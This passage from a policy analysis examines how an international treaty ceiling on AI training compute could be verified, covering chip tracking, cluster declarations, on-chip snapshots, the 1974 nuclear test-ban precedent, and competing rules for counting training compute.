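More efficient chips will also let a site with the same power supply do more computation. Outsiders can detect a site's power use, but the ceilings limit operations, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. The Omaha site now has about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and Epoch AI's projection for late 2028 implies about 2,300. A 10 MW site with that later mix of chips would hold around 23,000 H100-equivalents, so the smallest run that outsiders could expect to notice would have more than doubled in size.

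### The cost of a low ceiling

Given these detection limits, a low ceiling is much harder to police than a high one. Breaking a 10^27 ceiling within 90 days takes a site of about 170 MW, which would be hard to hide. Breaking a 10^24 ceiling in the same time takes 130 chips, which would fit in two of the containers that Koopmanschap and Barten describe. A 10^25 ceiling isn't much easier to police, since a site with the 1,300 chips needed to break it is still well below the size that satellites can reliably detect.

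Lowering the ceiling from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP would also ban smaller runs that a state could probably carry out unnoticed, while states that kept their promise would give up those runs. It would not make any particular run harder to detect, because a run of 10^26 FLOP needs the same 13,000 chips under either ceiling.

Whether outside observation is enough depends on which runs the parties fear. If they fear only runs at today's frontier, around 10^27 FLOP, a 10^24 ceiling gives them a wide margin, because a cheat would have to exceed it a thousandfold and would probably be noticed before reaching that scale. If they think a run of 10^25 could be dangerous, now or once better methods reduce the compute needed, satellites and power meters won't be enough, and they would need to know where nearly every chip is.

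A low ceiling could also damage relations between parties even if all of them were complying. Neither the United States nor China could show that the other had no hidden group of 130 chips. Before signing, each would have to decide how much undetectable cheating it could tolerate.

### Declaring clusters of more than 16 chips

The MIRI draft tries to close this gap with a rule about hardware. Every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, open to inspection. Scher and colleagues apply the rule to chips in the same place, chips joined by links with a total capacity above 25 gigabits per second, and chips networked to work on a task together. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would be over the limit. So would a cluster with more total memory than 16 H100s, even if it were slower. (The memory limit is there to make it harder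 to spread a run over many small clusters.)

The number 16 comes from the training limits. Sixteen chips need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so an undeclared cluster of that size could exceed the ceiling only by running almost continuously for that long, and someone might report or find it in that time.

The rule also changes what an accuser has to prove. If an inspector found 200 H100s in an undeclared warehouse, that would be a breach, whatever the chips had been computing. The inspector could prove it by counting the chips, without having to reconstruct a training run that might have left no trace.

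Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to locate, but they are uncertain about clusters of 1,000 and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. They expect satellites to help somewhat at 1,000 chips and not at all at 100. For smaller clusters, they rely on compulsory reporting, sales records, interviews, whistleblowers, payments to owners who hand over their chips, and sting operations against smugglers.

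Most of these methods work best when the local government wants to find the chips. If a company hid 100 H100s, a cooperative government could use police, tax records and former employees to look for them. If the government itself were hiding them, foreign inspectors would depend much more on spies, whistleblowers and spot checks of sales data. Scher and colleagues argue that even a secret state programme will probably have bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point.

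The timetable starts with the largest clusters, because those could break the ceiling soonest. A cluster of 1,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, so the authorities should have found all clusters larger than that by day 10. A cluster of 100 chips would take 117 days, so the target for finding clusters larger than that is day 100. For clusters of between 16 and 100 chips, the target is two years. The draft agreement allows less time, obliging each party to locate and consolidate every cluster above the 16-chip limit within 120 days. If the longer timetable is realistic, many parties would be in breach by the end of the first year, even if they had hidden nothing.

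New chips would be easier to track than old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to a declared site. They would then need to search for hidden chips mostly at the start of the agreement, and any they missed would gradually wear out or fall behind newer chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that a chip typically works for only a few years, though that is long enough to train a model.

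### Checking what declared chips are doing

Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what the chips have been computing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes building software into each chip that would stop it briefly at random moments and store only a hash of the part of the model in its memory. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the data. Nobody could produce different data with the same hash, so a developer could not later pass off another model as the one on the chip.

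The developer would also have to keep a transcript of the run: the training data, the settings and copies of the model saved at intervals. Inspectors would pick a few pairs of consecutive copies, repeat the training from the earlier copy in each pair, and check that the result was close to the later one. This would take far less compute than repeating the whole run. A genuine transcript that matched the snapshot would show how the developer had trained the model and how many FLOP it had taken.

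Companies and governments wouldn't want foreign inspectors to read their data or copy their models. Shavit therefore proposes running the check on a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both sides have examined and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer would load the transcript there, and the inspectors would learn only whether it passed.

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip, only enough to have a good chance of catching one that took part in a forbidden run. For a 90 percent chance of catching a run that takes 30 days, Shavit's formula comes to roughly:

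chips to check per month = 2.3 / (share of all chips that took part × 0.95)

If a chip records a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95 percent chance of recording at least one in 30 days. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, a 10^24 FLOP run lasting 30 days uses about 390 chips, or one in 52,000 of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. To have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one chip with a snapshot from that run, inspectors would have to check about 1.5 million chips a year, chosen at random. For a 10^27 FLOP run, they would have to check about 1,500.

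If one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, as Shavit assumes, a 10^24 ceiling would need about 1,500 inspectors and a 10^27 ceiling would need two. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. A low ceiling therefore makes declared chips more expensive to check, although 1,500 inspectors would cost little compared with the data centres.

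These numbers assume that the run reaches twice the ceiling, because a snapshot from the first 10^24 FLOP is not evidence of a violation. They are also for catching a run within about a month of its end. To stop one before it reached the ceiling, inspectors would have to look for smaller runs and so check more chips.

Shavit acknowledges gaps in the scheme. The most serious is that researchers have found ways to fake the kind of transcript it needs, and a government might be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original run. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and some would have to be exempt until the software can distinguish this work from training, which it can't easily do now. Older chips may lack the necessary security features. Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat those features, so Shavit wants inspectors to check the chips by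 hand for tampering.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look for safety in redundancy. Drawing on the existing literature and 18 expert interviews, they describe six ways to check compliance, which they call layers. Each could, if fully developed, work largely independently of the others:

- security features inside the chips that record what they run
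- devices on the network cables that copy the data passing between chips, for comparison with what the operator has declared
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The sensors would support compute accounting, as Baker and colleagues call it. Inspectors would use the power readings to estimate how much computing a site had done, then compare that with the total for the jobs the operator had declared. If a site had used enough power for 10^26 FLOP and its declared jobs came to 6 × 10^25, the operator would have to explain the other 4 × 10^25. The inspectors would also repeat parts of the declared jobs to check that the operator had not exaggerated them to hide a secret run.

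Only some of the means of observing a training run from outside exist today. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and spying need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Some AI chips already have features such as secure boot, which stops a chip from starting up with unapproved software. Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that cheats would probably be able to get around the chip features and the external devices until researchers made substantial progress. Suitable network devices and sensors still had to be designed or identified, and trusted clusters had to be built. A year later, Koopmanschap and Barten still described the proposals for monitoring declared sites as unfinished.

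Baker and colleagues also limit their study to the use of thousands of chips for several months, which covers runs of roughly 10^25 FLOP and above. It does not cover a 10^24 FLOP run on 130 chips, so their cautious optimism does not apply to the MIRI ceiling.

Scher and colleagues estimate that chip features able to withstand a determined government would take another two to five years to develop. Until then, they propose putting inspectors and tamper-proof cameras in the data centres. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could also have the operator install slow cables that let a site run existing models but not train large new ones. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

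That last resort is crude but hard to cheat, because an inspector can easily tell whether a data centre is drawing power. It would also be expensive, and governments would resist it most at military and intelligence sites, where foreign inspectors are least welcome. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, so governments would be more willing to sign it but could also evade it more easily.

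AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that it would be extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run from inspectors who could question staff and examine the equipment. This is plausible for a large declared site, where a forbidden run would occupy thousands of chips for weeks and many employees would know about it. It is less plausible for a 130-chip run at a site with 100,000 chips, which would use about a thousandth of the capacity, or for a site that inspectors don't know exists.

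### The 150-kiloton precedent

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem verifying the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. The limit was clear, but neither side could measure the other's explosions directly, so each had to infer their yield, or explosive power, from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away.

The strength of seismic waves depends on the rock as well as the explosion. The rock beneath the American test site in Nevada weakens the waves more than the rock beneath the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore registered perhaps 0.35 magnitude units higher than an equal one in Nevada. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula without correcting for this could mistake a lawful 150-kiloton Soviet test for one of about 400 kilotons. Even with a correction, American officials put the uncertainty at about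 a factor of two, so a test estimated at 150 kilotons could have been anywhere from 75 to 300.

The negotiators had foreseen part of the problem. Under a protocol to the treaty, the two sides were to exchange geological data and the yields of past tests so that each could calibrate its estimates. But the exchange was to follow ratification, and the United States did not ratify the treaty for 16 years. Both governments said in the meantime that they would respect the limit. They also had an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because nobody could predict a bomb's yield exactly.

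In the 1980s, the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet nuclear tests had likely violated a 150-kiloton limit. Soviet officials made the same complaint about American tests. Many seismologists thought the administration's estimates of Soviet yields did not correct enough for the rock at the test site. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, found the Soviet record consistent with the limit.

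The United States and the Soviet Union settled the matter by letting each other measure nuclear tests on site. In 1988, each side brought its own instruments to the other's test site and measured an explosion there. In one American method, the shock wave crushed a cable buried near the bomb, and the Americans calculated the yield from the speed of the crushing. A 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty gave each side the right to take on-site measurements of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force that December, two months after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test.

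Uncertainty about utilisation and running time affects estimates of a training run's compute much as uncertainty about the surrounding rock affected estimates of a nuclear test's yield. If two governments had only satellite images and power estimates, they could agree on a ceiling of exactly 10^24 FLOP and still argue for years about whether a cluster had exceeded it. Experience with the test ban suggests settling access to the sites before the limit takes effect, and agreeing in advance how far an estimate must exceed the ceiling to count as a breach.

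Training runs are harder to monitor from a distance than nuclear tests were. Seismometers abroad detected every large explosion within minutes, so the two sides argued only about its size. A training run sends out no such signal, and outsiders may never learn that it took place. Inside the building, a cluster's logs can record its operations far more exactly than any cable could measure a nuclear explosion, but the two sides would then have to agree on which of those operations belonged to the same run.

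## What counts as one training run

Until a few years ago, a model's training compute came to about the same total under any definition of a training run. Pre-training took 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff. Developers now also use a lot of compute for generating training data, for models that teach or grade other models, and for longer post-training. The same model can therefore fall above or below a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, depending on which of these uses count under the treaty.

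### What each text includes

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. This covers pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training reinforces the successful ones. It also covers large hyperparameter searches, in which developers train many versions of a model to find good values for settings chosen before training, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Generating text with a finished model does not optimise its parameters, so it seems to fall outside the definition, even if the text later becomes training data.

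The draft treaty that Miotti and Wasil published in 2023 bases its thresholds on the compute "required to develop" an AI system but doesn't define development. A developer could therefore count only the final training run, while an accuser could also include the compute used in all the work leading up to it.

The rules posted online in 2023 count every computation in a model's causal history. The count is recursive, so if model A generated training data for model B, and B generated training data for model C, then C's total includes the compute used to train A. The count reaches back to September 2021. A developer who starts from random parameters and uses only data that provably existed before that date does not need to look any further back.

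In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre also defines a model's total by cause, counting every digital computation whose result, if different, could have changed the model. A developer has to assume that an earlier computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it had no effect. Taken literally, this covers an enormous amount of computation, including a search engine's ranking if it influenced which web pages the developer collected. Aguirre therefore stops the count wherever a human has significantly changed the input, and leaves out trial models that a human decided to discard. For a single model trained on material written by people, Aguirre accepts the training total that companies usually report.

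*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for counting the money and compute a developer uses. They are meant for laws in general, not for a treaty. Developers would count all the compute they use on a project, including compute that the final model did not strictly need. They could leave out models and data that others had released openly and free of charge, and work done only to reduce risks to society. They could estimate figures they had no practical way to obtain, but would have to produce an itemised report for auditors. Regulators would set separate thresholds for compute and money, and would regularly update both the thresholds and the accounting rules.

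The most detailed official rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to apply the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In principle, companies should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. They must include the compute used to generate synthetic data (training data produced by a model) unless the data is public. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100.

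But the guidelines list many exceptions. Companies need not count the training of a teacher model whose outputs they use, or of auxiliary models such as those that score answers. They can also leave out tests of the finished model and experiments that improved it only through what staff learned from them. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

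### Number formats and repeated work

Computers can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes each number less precise but lets a chip work faster. An H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8 bits.

Scher and colleagues count either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore still counts as one operation, while a 32-bit operation counts as more than one. The European Commission counts every operation equally. The rules posted online in 2023 give each format a weight, from 0.7 for a 4-bit multiplication to 1.3 for a 32-bit one, with 16-bit at 1.2. They suggest basing the final weights on how well models trained in each format predict text.

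These rules give the following totals for a run of 9 × 10^23 operations, assuming that one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit operations and that additions count the same as multiplications.

| Format used throughout | Scher and colleagues | Rules posted online in 2023 | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 9 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^23 |
| 8-bit | 9 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^23 |
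| 16-bit | 9 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^23 |
| 32-bit | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^23 |

Miotti and Wasil's treaty defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation and gives no rate for converting other formats. Developers now do most of their training in 16 or 8 bits, so a literal reading could exclude most of a modern run from the count. This is surely unintended, and one added sentence would fix it.

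Recomputation makes about as much difference as the number format. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again when needed. If they do this throughout, each token takes about eight operations per parameter instead of six. A run counted as 9 × 10^23 FLOP at six operations per parameter would then take 1.2 × 10^24. The Commission does not count recomputation. Scher and colleagues count the operations "done", which seems to include it, so this run would exceed their ceiling.

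Casper and colleagues criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, for advising companies to leave out recomputation and abandoned versions of a model when counting training compute. Casper and colleagues want to count even multiplications by zero, which contribute nothing to the result, because the chip performs them anyway. This would help treaty inspectors, who could measure what the chips did without having to ask which operations were useful.

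The Commission also allows an error of 30 percent in either direction, so a company that reported 9 × 10^23 FLOP could have used between 6.3 × 10^23 and 1.17 × 10^24. That margin is acceptable for deciding who has to file a notification, but too wide for enforcing a ban at 10^24.

### One model under six rules

Suppose a developer wants to train a student model under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The developer already has a teacher model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP to generate synthetic data with it. A reward model, which scores the student's answers during post-training, takes 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. The student's own run takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP. During development, the developer also trains and discards three other versions of the student, using 6 × 10^23 FLOP for each.

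| Rule | Teacher | Synthetic data | Reward model | Discarded trials | Total with the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Separate run | No rule | Separate run | Separate runs, or one search | 9 × 10^23 or 2.7 × 10^24 |
| 2023 draft treaty | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | 9 × 10^23 to 4.3 × 10^25 |
| Rules posted online in 2023 | Counted | Counted | Counted | Unclear | 4.1 to 4.3 × 10^25, before weights |
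| Aguirre | Counted | Counted | Counted | Left out if a human rejected them | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Casper and colleagues | Counted, unless open and free | Counted | Counted | Counted | 4.3 × 10^25, or 3 × 10^24 with an open teacher |
| European Commission | Left out | Counted, unless public | Left out | Left out | 1.1 × 10^24 |

The totals differ by a factor of almost 50, and nearly all of the difference comes from the teacher. The smaller items still matter to a developer close to the ceiling. Under the Commission's rules, counting the synthetic data raises the model's total from 9 × 10^23 to 1.1 × 10^24, and publishing that data would bring it back under 10^24. This makes no difference in the EU, where the threshold is ten times higher, but a treaty that copied the rules and set its ceiling at 10^24 would have the odd result that a developer could comply by publishing its data.

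Under the MIRI draft, the three discarded trials and the student are each under the ceiling if they count as separate runs. If the trials belong to a large hyperparameter search, they and the student are arguably one training run of 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which the draft would forbid. The draft's definitions don't specify how many trials make a search large, or how similar they have to be.

The MIRI draft gives officials other ways to deal with such a model. The student, the reward model and the trials each use more than 10^22 FLOP, so they would need advance approval and could use only approved techniques. The draft also covers data generation methods, so the technical body could refuse to approve training on the outputs of much larger models, even though the FLOP count excludes the teacher.

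The 2023 draft treaty would have prohibited the developer from using the teacher, because it bans possessing or using any model above 10^24. Aguirre's proposal would allow the student, since 4.1 × 10^25 is far below the ceiling of 10^27, but would require the developer to register it. Aguirre's total would rise to 4.3 × 10^25 if software had chosen among the trials instead of a person. It could fall sharply if people had rewritten the synthetic data, because the count stops at a significant human change, though Aguirre does not define how much rewriting is significant.

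Casper and colleagues' exemption for open models has a similar effect. If another company had released the teacher openly, the total would be 3 × 10^24 instead of 4.3 × 10^25, though the student would be the same. They defend the exemption by arguing that anyone can already use an open model and that the compute behind it is often impossible to trace. To prevent abuse, they suggest still counting anything the same developer released recently, for instance in the six months before the project began.

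Casper and colleagues' exemption for safety work would also be harder to apply under a ban. The reward model's 5 × 10^22 FLOP would be exempt if it only taught the student to refuse criminal requests, but would count if it also made the student better at mathematics. They would require a justification that auditors could check, because developers have an incentive to describe ordinary improvements as safety work. That incentive would be stronger if a model's legality depended on the exemption.

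### How much the teacher contributes

Distillation, or training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters, and that training it took only 3 percent of the compute used for the teacher. DistilBERT's total is therefore 3 percent of the teacher's if only the student's run is counted, and 103 percent or slightly more under a causal count, which includes the teacher's run. Both figures are correct, but anyone who used the lower one to estimate what the model could do would be badly misled.

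DistilBERT is tiny by current standards, so its 3 percent may not be the usual saving. But large companies distil models too. Meta used a larger model, Behemoth, to help train the small and medium versions of Llama 4, mainly because small models are faster and cheaper to run.

Synthetic data poses the same problem in a milder form. According to Epoch AI, generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, which is unusually high. Microsoft trained the 14-billion-parameter model on about 10 trillion tokens, which comes to 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP at six FLOP per parameter per token. Adding the synthetic data brings the total to about 1.05 × 10^24, so phi-4 exceeds the MIRI ceiling only if the count includes that data. Much of the data came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a far larger model, whose training would make up most of any count that included the models used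 to generate the data.

The definition of synthetic data is unclear. Epoch AI notes that developers also use models to grade and filter data written by people. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, had models generate practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. A rule that counted only generated text would miss some of this work.

Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 to show how a narrow count can mislead. DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million for training V3, but that figure left out the training of R1, the DeepSeek reasoning model whose outputs V3 had also learned from. The version of R1 that DeepSeek released was itself built on V3's base model, so a causal count would have to record which version came first and avoid counting the shared base twice.

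Counting a teacher model's training compute toward its student's total would keep the student's compute from being underestimated, but would create a bigger problem if the ceiling were low. Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, any student of a teacher trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP would exceed the limit before its own training began, so even a student small enough to train on a laptop would be illegal. The web also now contains a great deal of text written by ChatGPT and similar systems. Under a strict causal count, a developer who trained on recent web pages would have to include the compute of every model that wrote some of them, so the same ceiling would forbid almost all training on recent text, whatever the size of the run.

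The rules posted online in 2023 accept something close to this and offer data from before September 2021 as the safe choice. The Commission avoids it by not counting public synthetic data, which it considers hard to tell apart from other public data. A causal count is workable under Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27, because most existing teachers would fit under it. A broad counting rule therefore suits a high ceiling much better than a low one.

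### Training the same model again

Limiting each run does not limit the total compute that goes into a model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP in the spring and the same amount in the autumn. If the two periods count as separate runs, each is under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, although the model has received 1.8 × 10^24.

The MIRI draft would forbid this plan. If the autumn training continues the general training, it is probably part of the same pre-training run, which then exceeds 10^24. If it follows pre-training, it is post-training, which has a ceiling of 10^23. However, the draft leaves a gap for repeated post-training, because that ceiling applies to each run and the articles that set the limits have no rule for adding runs together. Twenty runs of 9 × 10^22 would total 1.8 × 10^24. Inspectors would have to approve each run in advance and could refuse, so the gap matters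 less than it would in a draft that relied on counting compute alone. Still, a sentence making the post-training ceiling cumulative for each model would clearly improve the draft.

The Commission treats everything a company does to its own model, from the start of the large pre-training run onwards, as work on the same model. The company has to estimate the total training compute before that run begins, track it throughout development, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will pass 10^25. A pre-training run that stopped at 9 × 10^24 would therefore leave only 10^24 for later training before the model reached that threshold.

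When another company does the later training, the rule makes that company responsible for the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 100 times the MIRI draft's post-training ceiling. If the second company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the largest class of models.

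The Commission made the limit relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the high threshold is meant to spare most companies that adapt existing models. This threshold makes sense for deciding who files the documents, but it would be a very loose ceiling because it would allow the most additional training on the largest models. The guidelines also have no rule for adding up the modifications that several companies make to a model one after another.

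Aguirre adds together the compute used for the original training, the fine-tuning, and any data preparation. With a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, this would make any fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B illegal, because the original model already used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues avoid that result with a separate ceiling for old models, but this requires a second definition.

Casper and colleagues mention another option: regulating a developer or a family of related models instead of each model separately. This would make it less important to decide when one model ends and another begins. They also point to a California bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have set a separate threshold for further work on models it already covered.

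### Training in several places

None of the six texts defines a run by its location. The law is fairly clear that if 20 sites train one model together, their operations count toward the same total, but an inspector at one site would see only a twentieth of the run.

Large companies already train single models across several data centres at once, as Google did with Gemini 2.5, released in 2025. Such sites have fast private connections, which matter because groups of chips usually combine their adjustments to the model after every step. Each group keeps a copy of the model and works on different examples. For a model with 10 billion parameters, stored in 16 bits each, one set of adjustments is about 20 gigabytes. Sending it takes less than a second over a fast data-centre link and nearly three minutes over an internet connection of one gigabit per second.

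Newer methods let each group of chips work alone for many steps before sending a compressed update. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect used one to complete INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. Training it on a trillion tokens took 6 × 10^22 FLOP and used as many as 112 H100s on three continents. The distance slowed training noticeably but did not make it impractical. The chips spent about 83 percent of the time computing, compared with 96 percent when all of them were in the United States.

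In 2025 the same company created INTELLECT-2 by applying reinforcement learning to an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Contributors around the world ran the model to produce attempts at problems, and a central group of chips used those attempts to adjust the parameters. Running a model is inference, which doesn't count as training on its own, but here the training depended on it. A treaty should therefore state that the computing used to produce such attempts counts toward the training run, wherever it takes place.

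Covenant-72B, a much larger project, followed in March 2026. It has 72 billion parameters, and its developers trained it over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. They described it as the largest pre-training run of its kind. It used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the rule of six, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. That is nearly half the MIRI ceiling, but about a thousandth of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used in the largest ordinary runs of late 2025.

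The computing used to train Covenant-72B would cost about half a million dollars in a data centre, at MIRI's price of around a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP. Its actual cost is hard to compare with this, because participants supplied their own machines and earned cryptocurrency for the work. About 20 took part at a time, each typically with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Eight B200s are about as fast as 18 H100s, so the MIRI draft's 16-chip rule would have required each participant to declare even a single server.

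These projects matter most for the lowest ceilings. They make it plausible that a group without a large data centre could reach 10^24 FLOP, but they are not evidence that anyone could reach 10^26 or 10^27 this way. They were also public and voluntary, and their participants had no reason to hide.

A developer can also spread a run over a few medium-sized sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart give the example of sites with 5,000 chips each. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, one such site would perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so three together would exceed 10^26. Scher and Thiergart expect most large runs to stay in a few big data centres as long as such runs are legal. They think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites under a ban, and they would rather track the chips than search for buildings.

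The MIRI draft's cluster limit also applies to chips that are far apart but work together on one task. Casper and colleagues treat organisations in a formal partnership as one developer, so that partners can't each report a separate share. They acknowledge that crowdsourced projects will need more detailed standards. Someone who joins such a project with one server may not know how many others are taking part, and a treaty would have to specify who is responsible for the total.

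### Combining finished models

Developers can also combine several models into one. If the models have the same design and a common starting point, averaging their parameters sometimes produces a better model than any of the originals. Suppose a developer averages two models that started from the same random parameters and were each trained in a separate run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission counts both runs, for a total of 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and a causal count would too. The MIRI draft has no explicit rule for this. The combined model may be lawful under it, because each run was under the ceiling and averaging is not obviously a process that "optimizes" anything.

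If both models started from the same trained base, the compute used to train that base should count only once. The developer would need to know where the two models' training diverged. This is easy inside one company but may be difficult for someone who has downloaded models from several sources.

Models can also work together without merging. One might write a plan, another carry it out and another check the result. Casper and colleagues would call this combination an AI system. Most of the drafts set their compute ceilings for individual models, but Aguirre's proposal covers the combination too, because its limit on the compute behind an output includes the training of every model that contributed. Four models trained separately with 3 × 10^26 FLOP each would all be under the ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, but the total compute behind an answer that drew on all four would be at least 1.2 × 10^27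 FLOP.

### Who could check the count

Some of the items a treaty might count are much easier for an inspector to confirm than others. The student model's own run takes place on particular chips over a particular period, so power readings, cluster logs and repeated samples of the training can help establish its total compute. Shavit's training transcript would show which data the developer used, but not who or what wrote it.

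To confirm the teacher model's total compute, inspectors would need records from whoever trained it, possibly years earlier and in a country outside the agreement. Many companies do not publish their compute figures. A developer that bought the synthetic data from another company might not know how much compute was used to generate it. Casper and colleagues suggest estimating this from the price paid and the market price of compute, and their separate spending threshold would give auditors an invoice to check. But a price set in one country's market is a weak basis for accusing a rival state of breaking a treaty.

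Motives would be even harder for inspectors to confirm. Under Aguirre's rule, the compute total depends on whether a human or a program rejected a trial, while under Casper and colleagues' rule it depends on whether some of the training served only to reduce risk. A company's auditor can check this by reading internal messages and questioning staff. Foreign inspectors might get the same access at a declared site, but they would have little reason to trust records that the host government could have edited.

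*Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Heim and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends counting everything that directly adjusts the deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions. The researchers warn that much of their guidance rests on limited data and informal conversations with company employees, and that they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier. They intend the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, so they did not design their counting rules for a ban.

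A narrow count is therefore the more practical basis for a ceiling that rival states have to verify. It should cover all of a model's training, across every run and site, and every operation the chips perform, in any number format. Inspectors could check most of this at declared sites. The count could also include the compute used to generate synthetic data for the run, if the developer generated it on declared chips.

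A narrow count cannot account for the teacher model. States could cover it with a separate rule on which models' outputs developers may train on, as the MIRI draft's list of approved techniques would allow. Inspectors would then have to establish where the training data came from, but not how many FLOP went into producing it. They would still depend heavily on the developer's own records. A student trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP could also still get much of its ability from a teacher trained with more than 40 times as much.

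## Effective compute and progress in algorithms

Better training methods or better data can improve a model without a larger teacher model or more FLOP. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although much of it comes from the data. The faster this progress is, the sooner a fixed ceiling stops limiting what models can do.

### Converting operations into capability

Effective compute puts training runs from different years on one scale:

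effective compute = training FLOP × efficiency factor

Effective compute is the FLOP used in training multiplied by an efficiency factor, which is how many times more FLOP a developer would have needed in a chosen base year to train an equally capable model. Suppose the base year is 2025 and methods become three times as efficient each year. One developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025. Another uses 10^24 FLOP in 2027, when the factor is 3 × 3 = 9, so the effective compute is 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The second model should be slightly more capable than the first, although it used an eighth of the FLOP and stayed within a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

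A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If a new method needs 10^22 FLOP to match the old one's performance at 2 × 10^22 FLOP, its gain is two.

The definition partly fails for distilled models, as Anson Ho explains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Distillation can train a student model with little compute, but a company whose largest teacher model took 10^25 FLOP to train cannot use it to get the model that a larger run would have produced.

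### The threefold estimate

The threefold yearly fall that the MIRI draft assumes comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 published results for language models from 2012 to 2023, each showing how well a model predicted a standard body of text. They then took the scaling law that relates loss to parameters (N) and training tokens (D), and let both become more valuable over time:

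effective parameters = N × e^(a × years since the base year)

effective tokens = D × e^(b × years since the base year)

A regression finds the values of a, b and the law's other constants that bring the predicted losses closest to the published ones. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the efficiency gains for parameters and tokens multiply. If a year's progress made each parameter worth 1.5 old ones and each token worth two, a developer could reach the same loss with a third of the compute.

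Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time was roughly 5 to 14 months, or a factor of about 1.8 to 5.3 a year. Epoch AI reports a much wider interval on updated data, a factor of 1.5 to 64 a year.

The regression also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. The developers with the most compute often have the best methods too, so the effects of compute and methods are hard to separate. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that correcting for this could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower.

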